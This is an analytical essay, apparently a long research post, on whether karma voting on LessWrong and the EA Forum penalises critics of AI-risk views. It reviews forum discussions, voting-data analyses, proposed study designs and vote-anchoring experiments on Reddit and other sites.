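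A commenter replying to the post pointed out that judges must withdraw from cases in which they have a stake, even though they spend years learning to be impartial. LessWrong's voters decide in a few minutes, often tired after work, and can already see how others have voted. The commenter thought that reading about biases doesn't reliably stop people from favouring their own side. This is a good reason to expect some bias from any group of voters, including AI optimists, but it doesn't show how much that bias lowers a critic's score.

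The same commenter wrote that they were posting partly to get used to being downvoted, and invited readers to downvote them. A newcomer to the 2012 thread had also invited downvotes, saying that by their usual standards readers ought to downvote his long, rude and disorganised comment. They upvoted it, and he conceded that he could no longer use it against them. The thread had asked for contrarians, so readers were more welcoming than usual.

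### Votes without reasons

Many people mind the lack of explanation more than the low score. Under *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, one user wrote that he had less reason to put effort into a post when somebody could heavily downvote it without saying why. Someone else proposed requiring a comment with every heavy vote, up or down. In November 2023 another user published a question asking why readers kept downvoting him, and it earned 30 karma.

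The user bhauth, whose complaint about the automatic limits led Arnold to admit a flaw in them, also said that true statements can do badly if too few readers already know them. In his experience, readers mark such comments as wrong without asking for evidence, and later readers see the disagreement and take away karma too.

bhauth mentioned a comment that he considered a straightforward fact, and he thought readers had downvoted it out of ignorance. Arnold took the complaint seriously but called the problem tricky, because confused people also write technical-looking comments, and a site full of them drives away people who do real work. He knew of no simple change to the software or the culture that would fix it. Voters who can't follow a technical comment have to guess whether its author is an expert or a crank, and they will probably guess "crank" more often when the conclusion sounds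 wrong to them.

People who get no explanation for downvotes can also guess the wrong reason. On the old version of LessWrong, a user lost a couple of dozen karma in a day and suspected that someone with a grudge was downvoting him. He later decided that most of the loss came from a rule that deducted 5 karma from anyone who replied to a comment already voted below a certain score. Others weren't sure that the rule explained the whole drop. The rule must also have discouraged people from explaining to a heavily downvoted critic what he had got wrong.

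In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, which Arnold cites as background to the team's approach, the site's founder, Yudkowsky, addressed readers who want to downvote a comment that seems poor but wonder whether they merely disagree with it. He told them to trust themselves. He had seen communities die because members trusted their moderators too little, and voters on a site with karma do part of the moderators' job. A forum can fail because nobody is willing to judge, but his advice discourages readers from stopping to ask whether they are voting against a conclusion, which is the one thing that might prevent stance bias.

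### The moderators' grid

Arnold gave the moderators' fullest answer in the question-and-answer part of his announcement of the rate limits. An imagined user says that he is only getting downvotes because he disagrees with the consensus. Arnold answers that if this happened a lot he would be quite worried, about the whole site and not just the limits. He thinks it does happen, but that the votes on a comment usually depend on its quality and its position together, in the following way:

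| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the consensus | Usually somewhat upvoted; heavily if funny or moving | Usually well upvoted |
| Contrarian | Usually somewhat downvoted; heavily if rude | Usually heavily upvoted |

He adds that medium-quality contrarian posts tend to get some upvotes. He thinks many LessWrong users enjoy a well-written attack on what the community believes, and he cites Karnofsky's and Christiano's critiques as proof. When he looks at the writing of people who complain, he usually finds that they argued badly or repeated an old point without addressing the standard rebuttals. He thinks these are "basically correct things to get downvoted and deprioritized".

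In the grid, as Arnold himself describes it, two equally weak comments get opposite treatment depending on which side they take. If the two really are equally weak, this is stance bias. Arnold says it is fair to ask whether weak comments on the popular side deserve their upvotes. His defence is that he basically trusts karma to separate writing that the site should have less of from writing that is at least plausibly good.

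The double standard has some further justification. Readers have limited time, and a weak comment supporting a view they have already examined does little damage because nobody needs to answer it. A weak objection may need an answer, and regulars who have already written that answer twenty times will want to discourage another request for it. Anyone with good reasons to be confident in the consensus should also expect a poor argument against it to reach a wrong conclusion more often than a poor argument for it.

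That defence works only when the consensus is right. When the consensus is wrong, weak arguments for it do more harm than weak arguments against it, because they make the mistake look better established and nobody checks them. LessWrong users can't know in advance which of their beliefs are mistaken, which is why Wei Dai wanted contrarians.

Under the grid, easily discouraged newcomers may also be more likely to leave before they write anything good if they dissent, a consequence Arnold doesn't discuss. Suppose, for illustration, that weak comments earn 2 points on the popular side and lose 3 on the other, while good comments earn 8 on the popular side and 12 on the other. Two newcomers each write five weak comments while learning the site's habits, then five good ones. The conformist finishes with 50 karma and the dissenter with 45. But the dissenter's first comment puts him at −3, where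 the software limits him to one comment a day, and he stays below zero until his seventh, while the conformist never falls below zero.

Arnold's evidence for the generous corner of the grid comes from two of the best-known critics the community has had. He describes the other corners from his extensive experience as a moderator, but he also decides which comments count as low-quality. He may be right about most of the complaints he has looked into, but he doesn't say how many there were, or how he would have rated the same comments if they had argued for the popular side.

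### People who stop writing

In the 2012 thread, one user tried to count the people who had mostly stopped voicing disagreement. Polls on the old site used karma, so the pollster posted one comment for people to upvote if they "generally no longer post or discuss opinions that disagree" with the consensus, and a second for them to downvote so that the pollster gained no karma overall. When another user looked, the first comment was at 5 and the second at −3. That user objected that people upvote poll options more readily than they downvote the balancing comment, so the poll would exaggerate the number of silenced dissenters. The pollster replied that the gap only meant that some voters thought the poll deserved karma, and that a rough number was enough.

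On either reading, only a handful of people had said yes. The larger problem is that respondents had no way to answer no. Five yes answers would be a lot if ten people had seen the question and very few if a thousand had. The poll also couldn't reach people who had already left the site, who would have been the most important to ask.

The poll also didn't ask for reasons. One user asked the pollster whether "no longer" was meant to cover people who had stopped being contrarian because of downvotes. The phrase would have covered many others too. Elsewhere in the thread, a user who had posted one or two comments a day for about two years, many of them disagreeing with the consensus, said that arguing there had been enjoyable and useful. This user had drifted away out of boredom but could still truthfully have voted yes.

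Another user wrote that he doubted several of the community's favourite ideas, including the expectation that an AI would improve itself very suddenly, and thought building a provably friendly AI was unfeasible. He said so whenever he felt like it, and none of his several hundred comments had a negative score. He also said that he didn't argue loudly, so his experience suggests that mild, occasional dissent was safe, but not that sustained campaigning was. A third user, who also doubted sudden self-improvement, thought that people with minority views learn to express them less often, mainly because their assumptions differ too much from everyone else's for the argument to be worth the trouble, and less because they fear downvotes.

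Bouchard nearly gave up on the EA Forum for different reasons. She complains mainly of rudeness: accusations of bad faith, and people using a "made me laugh" reaction to mock comments they disagreed with. She also objects to a pattern of downvotes, though one-off downvotes don't bother her much. She said she would probably warn other sceptics of imminent AGI that posting there is more pain than it's worth. By then the moderators had limited her to two comments a week, which they attributed to her manner and not her opinions. A moderator replied that they treat mocking reactions as a breach of the rules and almost always contact the person responsible. Yet Bouchard also said that of about five people she had argued with at length over two months, three had changed their minds in some significant way.

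These accounts are good evidence that some people feel deterred. They come from different years, both sites and people with little else in common, and several writers admit their own faults. The accounts can't show how often this happens, and they are even weaker evidence of why, because the writers don't know who voted against them or what those voters were thinking.

A LessWrong commenter suggested that people will put effort into attacking a mainstream view or defending a fringe one, but that someone who thinks a fringe view is wrong has little reason to argue with the people who hold it. On that account, LessWrong would be short of good AI optimists even if every voter were fair, because most people who think the case for catastrophe is mistaken wouldn't bother to argue against it.

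## What analyses of voting data show

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether LessWrong posts that reach one conclusion score lower than comparable posts that reach another. Published analyses sort voters by how they vote, or posts by topic, and none sorts LessWrong posts by whether the author expects AI to be catastrophic. An analyst with enough votes could make the comparison, but a writer who loses karma can only guess why, because votes come without names or reasons.

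### Voting across political camps

*Measuring open-mindedness*, a LessWrong post by the developers of an experimental website for political debate, describes the analysis closest to the complaint about partisan voting. Their software took each user's ratings of comments and looked for a few scales that would predict them. In a trial with 30 members of a political forum, two scales were enough, one running from left to right and the other from well written to poorly written.

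The developers then ran the site with LessWrong members only. These users differed little on the writing scale but a lot on a political one. The political scale didn't quite match left and right, so the developers named its two camps "populares" and "optimates", after factions in ancient Rome. In the first trial, both sides had upvoted their own camp much more often than the other, and one side had been several times more likely than the other to upvote opponents. Among the LessWrong members, one camp was still more generous to its opponents, but only by 27%. The developers estimated this gap at about 2.5 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 80 tries. They asked whether the more generous camp was more open-minded or had been reading better arguments.

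A commenter objected that the developers had defined the camps by the behaviour they were measuring, since the software inferred users' positions on the political scale from their votes and then split them at the average. Another commenter suggested how this could make one camp look more open-minded. Suppose half of the users are firm populares, a quarter are firm optimates and a quarter take no side. The software places them at 10, −10 and 0, so the average is 2.5, and the neutral users count as optimates because they fall below it. If firm partisans on both sides upvote 20% of their opponents' comments and neutral users upvote 50%, the "optimates" will upvote 35% of the other camp's comments and the populares only 20%.

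The developer who answered accepted that this could happen in principle but said it hadn't in the first trial, where users' positions on the scale roughly formed a bell curve. That doesn't rule it out for the LessWrong group.

Sorting LessWrong users into AI pessimists and optimists by what they upvote would create the same problem, because groups defined by their votes will always seem to vote alike. An analyst would have to learn users' opinions another way, such as from a survey or from what they write. Even then, a gap between the groups' votes wouldn't answer the developers' question, which one commenter called undecidable because the two groups may not agree on what a good comment is.

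### Comments on posts that readers dislike

Another LessWrong post about political debate used the site's data to graph the average number of comments on posts at each level of karma. Posts with a score of −1 averaged 20.1 comments (±3.4), and posts with +1 averaged 9.3 (±0.8). The writer concluded that the easiest way to get replies is to write something most readers dislike.

The margins of error are small enough that the difference is probably not due to chance. The curve implies that a dissenter's mildly unpopular post is usually argued with rather than ignored. This fits "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", which drew a long argument but modest karma.

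The curve doesn't show that readers were voting against the conclusions, though. They may downvote a muddled post and explain in the comments what is wrong with it. Scores near zero also mix posts that dozens of people disagreed about with posts that hardly anyone noticed. A post needs downvotes to fall below zero, so ignored posts probably collect at zero or just above and lower the average number of comments there. One commenter also pointed out that the comment totals include long side discussions that have little to do with the post.

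The writer wanted to reverse the incentive by ranking each argument only by the votes of people on the other side. In a debate about the minimum wage, for example, its supporters would decide which arguments against it appeared first. He invited readers to a trial in which they would submit arguments on set questions, rate 15 arguments by other people, and see how supporters, opponents and neutral readers had rated their own. A commenter replied that few LessWrong posts have just two sides. This is a bigger problem for a ranking system than for measuring bias, because an analyst measuring bias can choose a question that divides people and ask them which side they are on.

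### The same posts on two forums

Some people publish the same post on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Because the text is identical, a difference between the two scores must come from something else, such as the readers. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get* (2025), Mikolaj Kniejski collected 189 of these posts, published between 6 March and 29 September 2025, and sorted them into six categories. He used EA Forum karma as a rough measure of quality and estimated how much LessWrong karma posts in each category earned per point of EA Forum karma.

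| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma per point of EA Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: risks and hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety: facts and news | 32 | 0.80 |
| AI safety: practical matters, such as jobs and advice | 31 | 0.97 |
| Setting priorities between causes | 24 | 0.42 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 0.34 |

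A post about productivity or rationality with 100 karma on the EA Forum would have about 161 on LessWrong, and a post about animal welfare would have about 34. LessWrong readers evidently care less about causes outside AI, as Kniejski expected.

These categories group posts by topic, regardless of which side they take. The first category was for any AI safety post that didn't fit the other two, and one of Kniejski's examples from it is a long critique of the models behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Critics and pessimists therefore share one coefficient, which could hide large differences in how LessWrong voters treated them. Suppose 61 of the 71 posts earned 1.6 LessWrong points for each EA Forum point and the other ten, all critiques, earned only 0.9. If all 71 had similar EA Forum scores, the coefficient would still be 1.50, although the critiques earned little more than half as many LessWrong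 points as the other posts.

Comparing LessWrong with the EA Forum also hides any penalty that is the same on both sites. If voters on both marked optimists down by 30%, a post that deserved 100 karma on one site and 150 on the other would get 70 and 105, and the ratio would still be 1.5. Even if the method accounted for a post's stance, it could show only whether LessWrong treats dissent worse than the EA Forum does.

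Kniejski's model accounts for 59.4% of the variance in LessWrong karma, but he warned readers not to make much of this figure because the model has no intercept, a fixed number of points added to every post's predicted karma. The model therefore has to predict zero LessWrong karma for a post with zero EA Forum karma, and the usual measure of fit changes its meaning. That measure normally shows how much better a model predicts than guessing the average for every post. Without an intercept, statistical software generally compares the model with guessing zero every time, which is a much worse guess.

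If the LessWrong scores had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, guessing 50 for every post would "explain" half of the variance by this measure, even though the guess doesn't distinguish between posts. A model with a reported fit of 59.4% would then explain only about a fifth of the variation in scores between posts.

Kniejski also found that a few extreme posts strongly influenced the results. One, an announcement of a new YouTube channel, had 243 karma on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong. In a model of this kind, the coefficient for a category is

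sum of (EA Forum karma × LessWrong karma) / sum of (EA Forum karma)²

A post with 243 karma adds 243², or 59,049, to the denominator, as much as nearly 150 posts with 20 karma each. If 31 ordinary posts each had 20 karma on the EA Forum and 30 on LessWrong, their coefficient would be 1.50, and adding the announcement would lower it to 0.44. The smaller categories have between 11 and 32 posts, so a couple of unusual posts could have produced most of the differences between them.

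### Themes before and after ChatGPT

A larger study looked at how discussion of AI risk on LessWrong changed when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. It covered 884 posts tagged as AI risk or alignment, from the year before the release and the year after.

The researchers first read some of the posts closely and identified two themes. "Abstract" discussions were about the danger of a future superintelligence with the wrong goals, while "tangible" ones were about the danger of people misusing current systems, for example to write malware. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each theme and used software to assign each post to the theme whose sentences it most resembled. They also classified a sample of 40 posts themselves, and the software matched their agreed answer for 85% of them.

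The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after. The researchers preferred a method that dropped the posts the software was least sure about. With that method, the average post moved towards tangible risk by about 0.4 standard deviations after ChatGPT, and by about 0.3 after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The study measured themes rather than votes. The researchers downloaded each post's votes and its author's karma, but they used votes only to pick the 20 highest-scoring posts and comments to read closely first. This made them less likely to notice kinds of argument that readers downvote.

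Writers on both themes describe AI as dangerous, so neither theme represents dissent. The software also couldn't have identified dissent, because a post arguing that a superintelligence won't wipe out humanity uses much the same words as one arguing that it will. The software would probably have classified both as abstract risk.

The researchers concluded that LessWrong had not split into ideological camps, since most authors wrote about both themes. That result depended heavily on which posts they counted. When they included posts that were hard for the software to classify, 94% of authors had written on both themes, but only 2.3% had among the clearest examples. Even a large overlap wouldn't show whether the two camps exist or how they treat each other, because an AI optimist and a pessimist could each write about both themes.

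### Karma compared with agreement and with later votes

Analysts can use the agreement scores on comments to check whether people upvote what they agree with. An EA Forum user compared these scores with karma in 2022, soon after the forum adopted the feature, and found a strong relationship. Commenters discussed three explanations. Readers may overrate comments they agree with. They may also agree mostly with true comments, which tend to be more useful. Comments that more people read will also collect more votes of both kinds.

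Anyone with the data could partly test the last explanation by counting how many comments with strongly negative agreement scores still have positive karma. Extra readers push both scores further from zero, but they don't decide whether a score is positive or negative. If readers separated approval from agreement, good arguments for unpopular positions would often have that combination of scores. Telling the other two explanations apart would be harder, because it would require an independent judgement of which comments are good.

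Another user noticed that the highest agreement scores on the EA Forum had all gone to comments defending the movement against questions or criticism, mostly about its leaders. Someone replied that the most committed members have heavier votes and are probably more likely to defend the movement, so a high score might not mean that many people agreed. The observation covers only a handful of comments on a different site, but it suggests that critics of a community's institutions could face a lot of voting power. Nobody appears to have published the correlation between karma and agreement scores on LessWrong, or checked whether it differs between comments by optimists and by pessimists.

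In the Annual Review, users vote again on some posts after at least several months. After the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, a user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between posts' karma and their Review votes, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.425 when he left out one post that readers had heavily downvoted because of who wrote it. A similar comparison for the EA Forum's Decade Review, which covered the effective altruism movement's first ten years, gave 0.47.

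Karma accounted for at most 18% of the variation in the first Review's votes, as measured by the squared correlation. Part of the mismatch between karma and Review votes arises because the Review includes only nominated posts, which leaves out most of the bad ones. Above about 150 karma, a higher score hardly predicted a better Review result. One user suspected that people upvote popular posts because they are popular. Another pointed out that before June 2018 every vote counted at the voter's full strength, which might have inflated the highest scores.

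Karma is loosely connected to results in the Review, so individual posts will often do much better or worse there than their karma suggests. Pope's podcast reply did worse, but this is weak evidence of bias. Testing for bias would require comparing many dissenting posts with many others that had the same karma, and nobody seems to have done that.

### Using language models as judges

The closest thing to a stance analysis is *ea forum cards*, a web page that profiles the 30 EA Forum users with the most karma. The language model GPT-5.5 scored up to ten randomly chosen posts by each user on 41 features, including the author's position on AI risk, from 1 for a sceptic to 10 for someone who thinks doom is likely.

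The makers didn't compare these scores with votes, and their sample is poorly suited to that. It has at most 300 posts, all by people who are among those voters have rewarded most, so critics who gave up are missing. The model could also see each post's karma and author. It was instructed not to let the name affect its scores, but high karma may still have led it to rate a post's reasoning more highly. The model also gives a 5 to any post that takes no position on AI risk, so these posts can't be distinguished from posts whose authors take a middle position.

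Alejandro Botas, working with Matt Brooks, had language models grade every fourth EA Forum post since the start of 2024, from 1 to 10, on features such as reasoning, use of evidence and overall quality. The models also estimated how famous the author was and how much debate the post would provoke. Botas then compared the grades with karma. The grades matched karma more closely when he used more capable models or more careful instructions, and he took this as a sign that the grades reflected real quality.

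One reader suspected that the models were really responding to tone or complicated language, which might also attract karma. Another noticed that a news update with job listings had scored especially high on quality. Botas admitted that karma was a flawed standard and thought the best check would be to have philosophers grade the same posts.

Adjusting quality grades to match karma would make them useless for measuring bias in karma. If readers mark optimists down, the grader will learn to mark them down too, and the analyst will miss the bias.

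### How equal averages can hide a penalty

The earlier example of pessimists' and optimists' posts showed that a penalty can vanish from the averages when critics choose whether to publish. A second invented example shows how an analyst could detect such a penalty. In this example, a post's karma is ten times its quality, measured from 1 to 10, but readers take 20 points off every critic's post. Critics know this and publish only if they expect at least 40 karma, while everyone else publishes regardless. Each group's posts are spread evenly over the quality levels at which it publishes.

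| Quality | Karma of other people's posts | Karma of critics' posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | not published |
| 4 | 40 | not published |
| 6 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The averages are the same, but at each level of quality where both sides publish, the critic gets 20 points less. An analyst with good ratings of quality would see this by fitting the equation

karma = a + b × quality + c × critic

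where "critic" is 1 for a critic's post and 0 for any other. In this example b is 10 and c is −20, which is the penalty.

Real ratings of quality are never that accurate. Suppose half of the variation in the ratings among posts on the same side is random error. The error weakens the measured link between quality and karma, so b comes out at about 5 instead of 10. The critics' posts are 2 points better on average, so the equation now predicts only 10 extra points of karma from their quality, and the estimated penalty is 10 instead of 20. Whenever the two sides have equal average karma, as they do here, the estimated penalty is the true penalty multiplied by the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variation within each side that isn't random error.

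Unreliable quality ratings can also make critics seem penalized when they aren't. Suppose readers treat everyone equally, but the critics in the sample are newcomers who publish only posts of quality 2 and 4. Their karma averages 30, against 50 for everyone else, entirely because of the quality of their posts. With the same unreliable ratings, the equation would account for only half of the 20-point gap, and the other half would look like bias. Both sides in the dispute therefore have reason to want reliable ratings.

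Prejudiced raters would distort the results differently. In the original example, if the raters share the site's opinions and rate every critic's post one point too low on quality, half of the penalty disappears from the results, and all of it disappears if they rate the posts two points too low.

### What a sound test would involve

A sound test would start with every post on AI risk from a given period, whatever its score, not just the ones people remember. The ChatGPT study showed that researchers can download the texts, votes and author karma from the site.

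Coders would then have to classify each post's stance without seeing its author, date, score or comments. They should rate separately how likely the author thinks catastrophe is, how soon the author expects powerful AI, and whether the post criticises the community, because a single scale would mix up these kinds of dissent. At least two people should code each post, and the researchers should report how often the coders agree. In the ChatGPT study, three people sorting posts into just two themes agreed about 80% of the time, and stance may be harder to judge.

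Other people would rate quality, also without seeing scores or names. *GuessTheKarma* (2018), a study of the link-sharing site Reddit, describes a useful method. Several players judged each pair of image posts, and the researchers treated the majority's choice as the truth. Comparing two pictures takes seconds, but comparing two 9,000-word critiques could take an afternoon, so a study of LessWrong would need far more of each rater's time.

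Raters will see a post's conclusion when they read it, so the researchers could recruit pessimists, optimists and people with no stake in the matter, and report each group's ratings separately. If optimists' posts earned less karma than their quality justified even by the pessimists' ratings, rater bias would be an unlikely explanation. It would also help to ask raters narrow questions, such as whether a post states its opponent's argument correctly and answers the usual rebuttals.

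In *Meta*, a LessWrong discussion about karma and the site's mainstream positions, one commenter listed other features he would measure first. They were how much of a comment denies something instead of proposing an alternative or asking for clarification, whether the writer ignores reasons he has already been given, and whether the writer is both strident and incoherent. These are sensible candidates, because a critic who simply repeats himself may deserve his low score.

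Tone is harder to account for. Some critics say they write harshly because readers have treated them harshly. If that is true, adjusting for tone will remove part of the effect being studied. Without this step, though, an analysis will count penalties for rudeness as penalties for dissent. The researchers could report results with and without the adjustment.

They would also have to adjust for several things that affect karma whatever a post argues:

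- **Date.** Average karma on the EA Forum rose steadily over time, as *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* showed in April 2021. If the same is true of LessWrong, comparing older critiques with newer posts by pessimists would create a false gap.
- **Topic.** All ten of the EA Forum's highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. The forum's staff explained that everyone feels able to vote on them. A reply to a famous podcast has the same advantage over a technical argument about training.
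- **Length.** Long posts probably take more work, and readers may reward that.
- **The author's karma when the post appeared.** Well-known authors get more readers.

Adjusting for an author's karma can mislead, because karma is the result of earlier votes. If readers have marked an optimist down for his views for years and he still has 5,000 karma, he is probably a better writer than a pessimist with the same total. Treating the two as equals makes the penalty for optimism look smaller than it is, unless the quality ratings capture the difference in their writing. Adjusting for whether a post reached the frontpage has a similar drawback, since moderators decide that and might also penalize dissent.

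Titles can affect votes too. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded everything that 309 Reddit users did on the site for a year. In 73% of cases, the users rated a post without first looking at its content. LessWrong readers may be more conscientious, and posts there usually contain the full text instead of a link. But a voter can see which side "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" is on without opening it. If dissenting posts with neutral titles did better than equally good ones whose titles stated their conclusions, that would suggest some people were voting on the position alone.

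The researchers should count upvotes and downvotes separately if the site will provide both. A net score doesn't show how divided readers were, and dissenting posts may well divide readers more than other posts do.

Suppose the true penalty is 10 karma, scores still vary with a standard deviation of 50 after all the adjustments, and one post in 20 is dissenting. To have an 80% chance of detecting the penalty at the usual 5% significance level, a test like this would need about 200 dissenting posts in a sample of about 4,100. That is nearly five times as many as the ChatGPT study had. People would have to read and rate at least the 200 dissenting posts and a similar number of others for comparison, which may be why nobody has run the test.

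Comments would be easier to study than posts. The ChatGPT study's 901 posts came with 12,768 comments, which are shorter and quicker to rate. Researchers could compare comments under the same post, which would keep the topic, the date and most of the readers the same. Recent comments also have agreement scores. The main complication is that early comments collect more votes than late ones, so researchers would have to allow for the order in which people wrote them. Results for comments also might not apply to long critiques, which most of the argument is about.

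Some statistical methods are meant to measure influences on voters without ratings of quality. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) applied one such method to three question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, with about 1.9 million answers in total. The method relies on an "instrumental variable", something that changes the suspected influence on voters but has no other connection with how they vote. For instance, if a technical fault randomly delayed the display of some scores, a researcher could use the delay to estimate how much seeing a score affects the next vote.

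The method might show how much LessWrong voters follow earlier votes or the author's reputation. Isolating the effect of an essay's stance seems harder, because almost anything that changes which side an essay takes also changes its argument. The sites would also provide far less data than Stack Exchange. A researcher can instead assign early votes and comments at random, as in the informal *LW anchoring experiment*.

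## What experiments on early votes and comments show

LessWrong readers can usually see a post's score before they vote, so the first few votes may influence later ones. Suppose 50 people vote on a critique, each adding or subtracting one point, and 60% of them like it. If they ignore one another's votes, it ends at +10. But if the first three voters all downvote it, and the resulting −3 makes later voters a little more critical, so that only half of the other 47 upvote it, it ends at about −3. The three downvotes directly account for less than 4 of the 13 points lost. The rest of the loss comes from readers who would have liked the critique if they hadn't seen its score.

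A low early score can hurt a post by lowering readers' opinion of it or by causing the site to show it to fewer people. A hostile first comment might do either. Ordinary voting records can't show how large these effects are, because a good post attracts upvotes both early and late. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding votes or comments at random.

### Branwen's planted comments

Gwern Branwen, a prolific LessWrong user, tried this on the site in 2012. In a chat that February, another user had remarked that the first comments under the highest-scoring articles often began with "upvoted", while an article he admired had only 23 points and a first comment that said "not upvoted". Someone replied that good posts probably cause both the upvotes and the comments. A third user said he sometimes wanted to upvote things because others had, though he usually voted before reading the comments.

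Branwen opened a second account and made some real contributions with it so that it would look genuine. Whenever he published something, he flipped a coin. On heads the second account commented "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "very interesting", and on tails it commented "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not very interesting". It never actually voted on the post. He recorded the post's karma 30 days later. He asked eight other frequent authors to join in and planned to continue for a year, but by September he had lost interest. *LW anchoring experiment* lists the results for 17 posts:

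| Planted comment | Posts | Karma after 30 days | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 8 | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44 | 35.5 |
| Criticism | 9 | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 21 | 19 |

Branwen estimated the karma gap between praised and criticised posts at about 0.77 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The 95% interval ran from 1.86 in favour of praise to 0.33 in favour of criticism, so it included zero. One praised post, by the blogger Scott Alexander, had 120 karma. When Branwen replaced its score with the average of the other praised posts, the estimated gap shrank from about 22 karma to 12.5.

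His method also assumed that karma follows a bell curve, which it doesn't, so he warned that there "may or may not be any actual anchoring effect". A test that uses only the rank order of the scores, and so doesn't assume a bell curve, gave a p-value of 0.11, or 0.20 with Alexander's post excluded. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Branwen still leaned towards believing in the effect, partly because another model gave extremely small p-values. That model was a poor choice because it assumes that the variance of the scores equals their mean. The criticised posts had a mean score of 21 and a variance of about 137, so the model understated the ordinary scatter in the scores and its p-values were too small.

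Branwen's experiment was too small. If the true effect were as large as his estimate, 17 posts would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time, and he would have needed more than 50 posts to reach 80%. Every post also had a planted comment, so even a clear gap between the two groups wouldn't have shown whether criticism lowered scores or praise raised them. Only the first would support the complaint that opponents can sink a post.

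The result was clearer for votes on the planted comments themselves. The praise averaged about −0.3 and the criticism about −6.4, although both were equally empty. Branwen concluded that LessWrong users were hostile to badly thought-out criticism but not to "fluffy praise". The comments had nothing to do with AI, so the votes don't show stance bias, but they do suggest that careless critics are downvoted more than careless admirers.

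### Planted votes on other sites

Two teams of researchers have run much larger experiments by planting votes instead of comments. For *Social influence bias*, published in *Science* in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with an unnamed news-sharing site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers planted 4,049 upvotes and 1,942 downvotes, according to NoCamels' *New study shows that online decision making is easily manipulated* (2013).

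The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone. Upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average, a gain of about half a point, since the average score on the site was only 1.9. They were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

The planted downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes from people who thought the low score undeserved. The final scores were not significantly different from those of untouched comments. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, explained that some users followed the downvote while others corrected it, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers downvoted fewer than half as many comments as they upvoted, so they could have missed a small lasting effect.

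An experiment on Reddit had a different result. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked new posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014. After a random delay of up to an hour, the program gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, they recorded each score, excluding their own vote.

| | News-sharing site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
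|---|---|---|---|
| Given an upvote | 4,049 | 30,998 | 35,704 |
| Given a downvote | 1,942 | 30,796 | 31,830 |
| Left alone | 95,290 | 31,225 | 28,952 |
| Average effect of the upvote | +25% | +11% | no significant gain |
| Average effect of the downvote | no significant change | −5% | −37% |

Other Reddit users did not fully offset the downvotes, but the damage to posts was modest. An earlier paper on the same posts, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), reported that one downvote lowered the median score from 2 to 1 but didn't reduce a post's chance of becoming extremely popular.

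The 37% fall for comments needs more caution. The program was supposed to give each treatment with equal probability, but it recorded about 6,750 more upvoted comments than untouched ones, a difference that chance would practically never produce. The paper also mentions 128,316 comments in one place but analyses 96,486 in another. If some groups lost comments more often than others, the groups may not have been comparable.

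Glenski and Weninger thought Reddit's ranking explained why their results differed from the earlier ones. Reddit puts high-scoring comments first and shows only 200 by default, so in a long thread one downvote can push a comment out of sight, and readers who don't see it can't vote it back up. *Meta* points out that comments on the other site were not sorted by popularity, so people who disagreed with a downvote could still come across the comment and reverse its effect.

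### Hostile comments under the same post

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, studied a situation closer to that of a critic who meets hostile replies. They advertised posts by Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, to about a million Facebook users. Everyone saw the same posts, but users were randomly assigned to see no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Real users had written the comments during an earlier campaign.

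Opposing comments on a post raised its reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments made little difference. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made people less favourable to the organisation's cause and cut their donations to it by 7.2%.

A critique on LessWrong could likewise draw a long argument in the comments and persuade few readers. If so, a busy comment section wouldn't show that the community had given the critic a fair hearing. But the 43% doesn't imply that hostile comments would raise a critique's karma, because Facebook's reactions include angry ones, whereas downvotes lower karma on LessWrong.

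### How far the results carry over to LessWrong

Reddit is the better guide to LessWrong because both sites sort by score. But a planted vote in these experiments was worth only one point, while a LessWrong user with 25,000 karma can take away 10 with one strong vote. A post starts with its author's own strong upvote, which gives established authors some protection. A 10-point downvote would put a newcomer's post at −9 and a post by another user with 25,000 karma at 0.

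Regulars on a forum know one another, so a regular probably has more friends there than a stranger does. In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Aral reported that a commenter's friends were quicker to vote up a comment with a poor score. A stranger who argues for an unpopular view may have nobody to do this, though none of the experiments tested that case.

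LessWrong's users may be harder to influence than Reddit's, since many have read about this kind of bias. Indirect evidence suggests that experience helps. Cicognani, Figini and Magnani (2022), in *Social influence bias in ratings*, found that earlier ratings swayed people who seldom wrote hotel reviews more than frequent reviewers. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), an observational study of a community that votes publicly and in sequence, found that later voters, mainly those on the edge of the community, tended to defer to earlier ones. If the same is true of LessWrong, the users with the most voting weight are the least likely to follow earlier votes, which favours weighted voting, but they may also be the most committed to the prevailing view.

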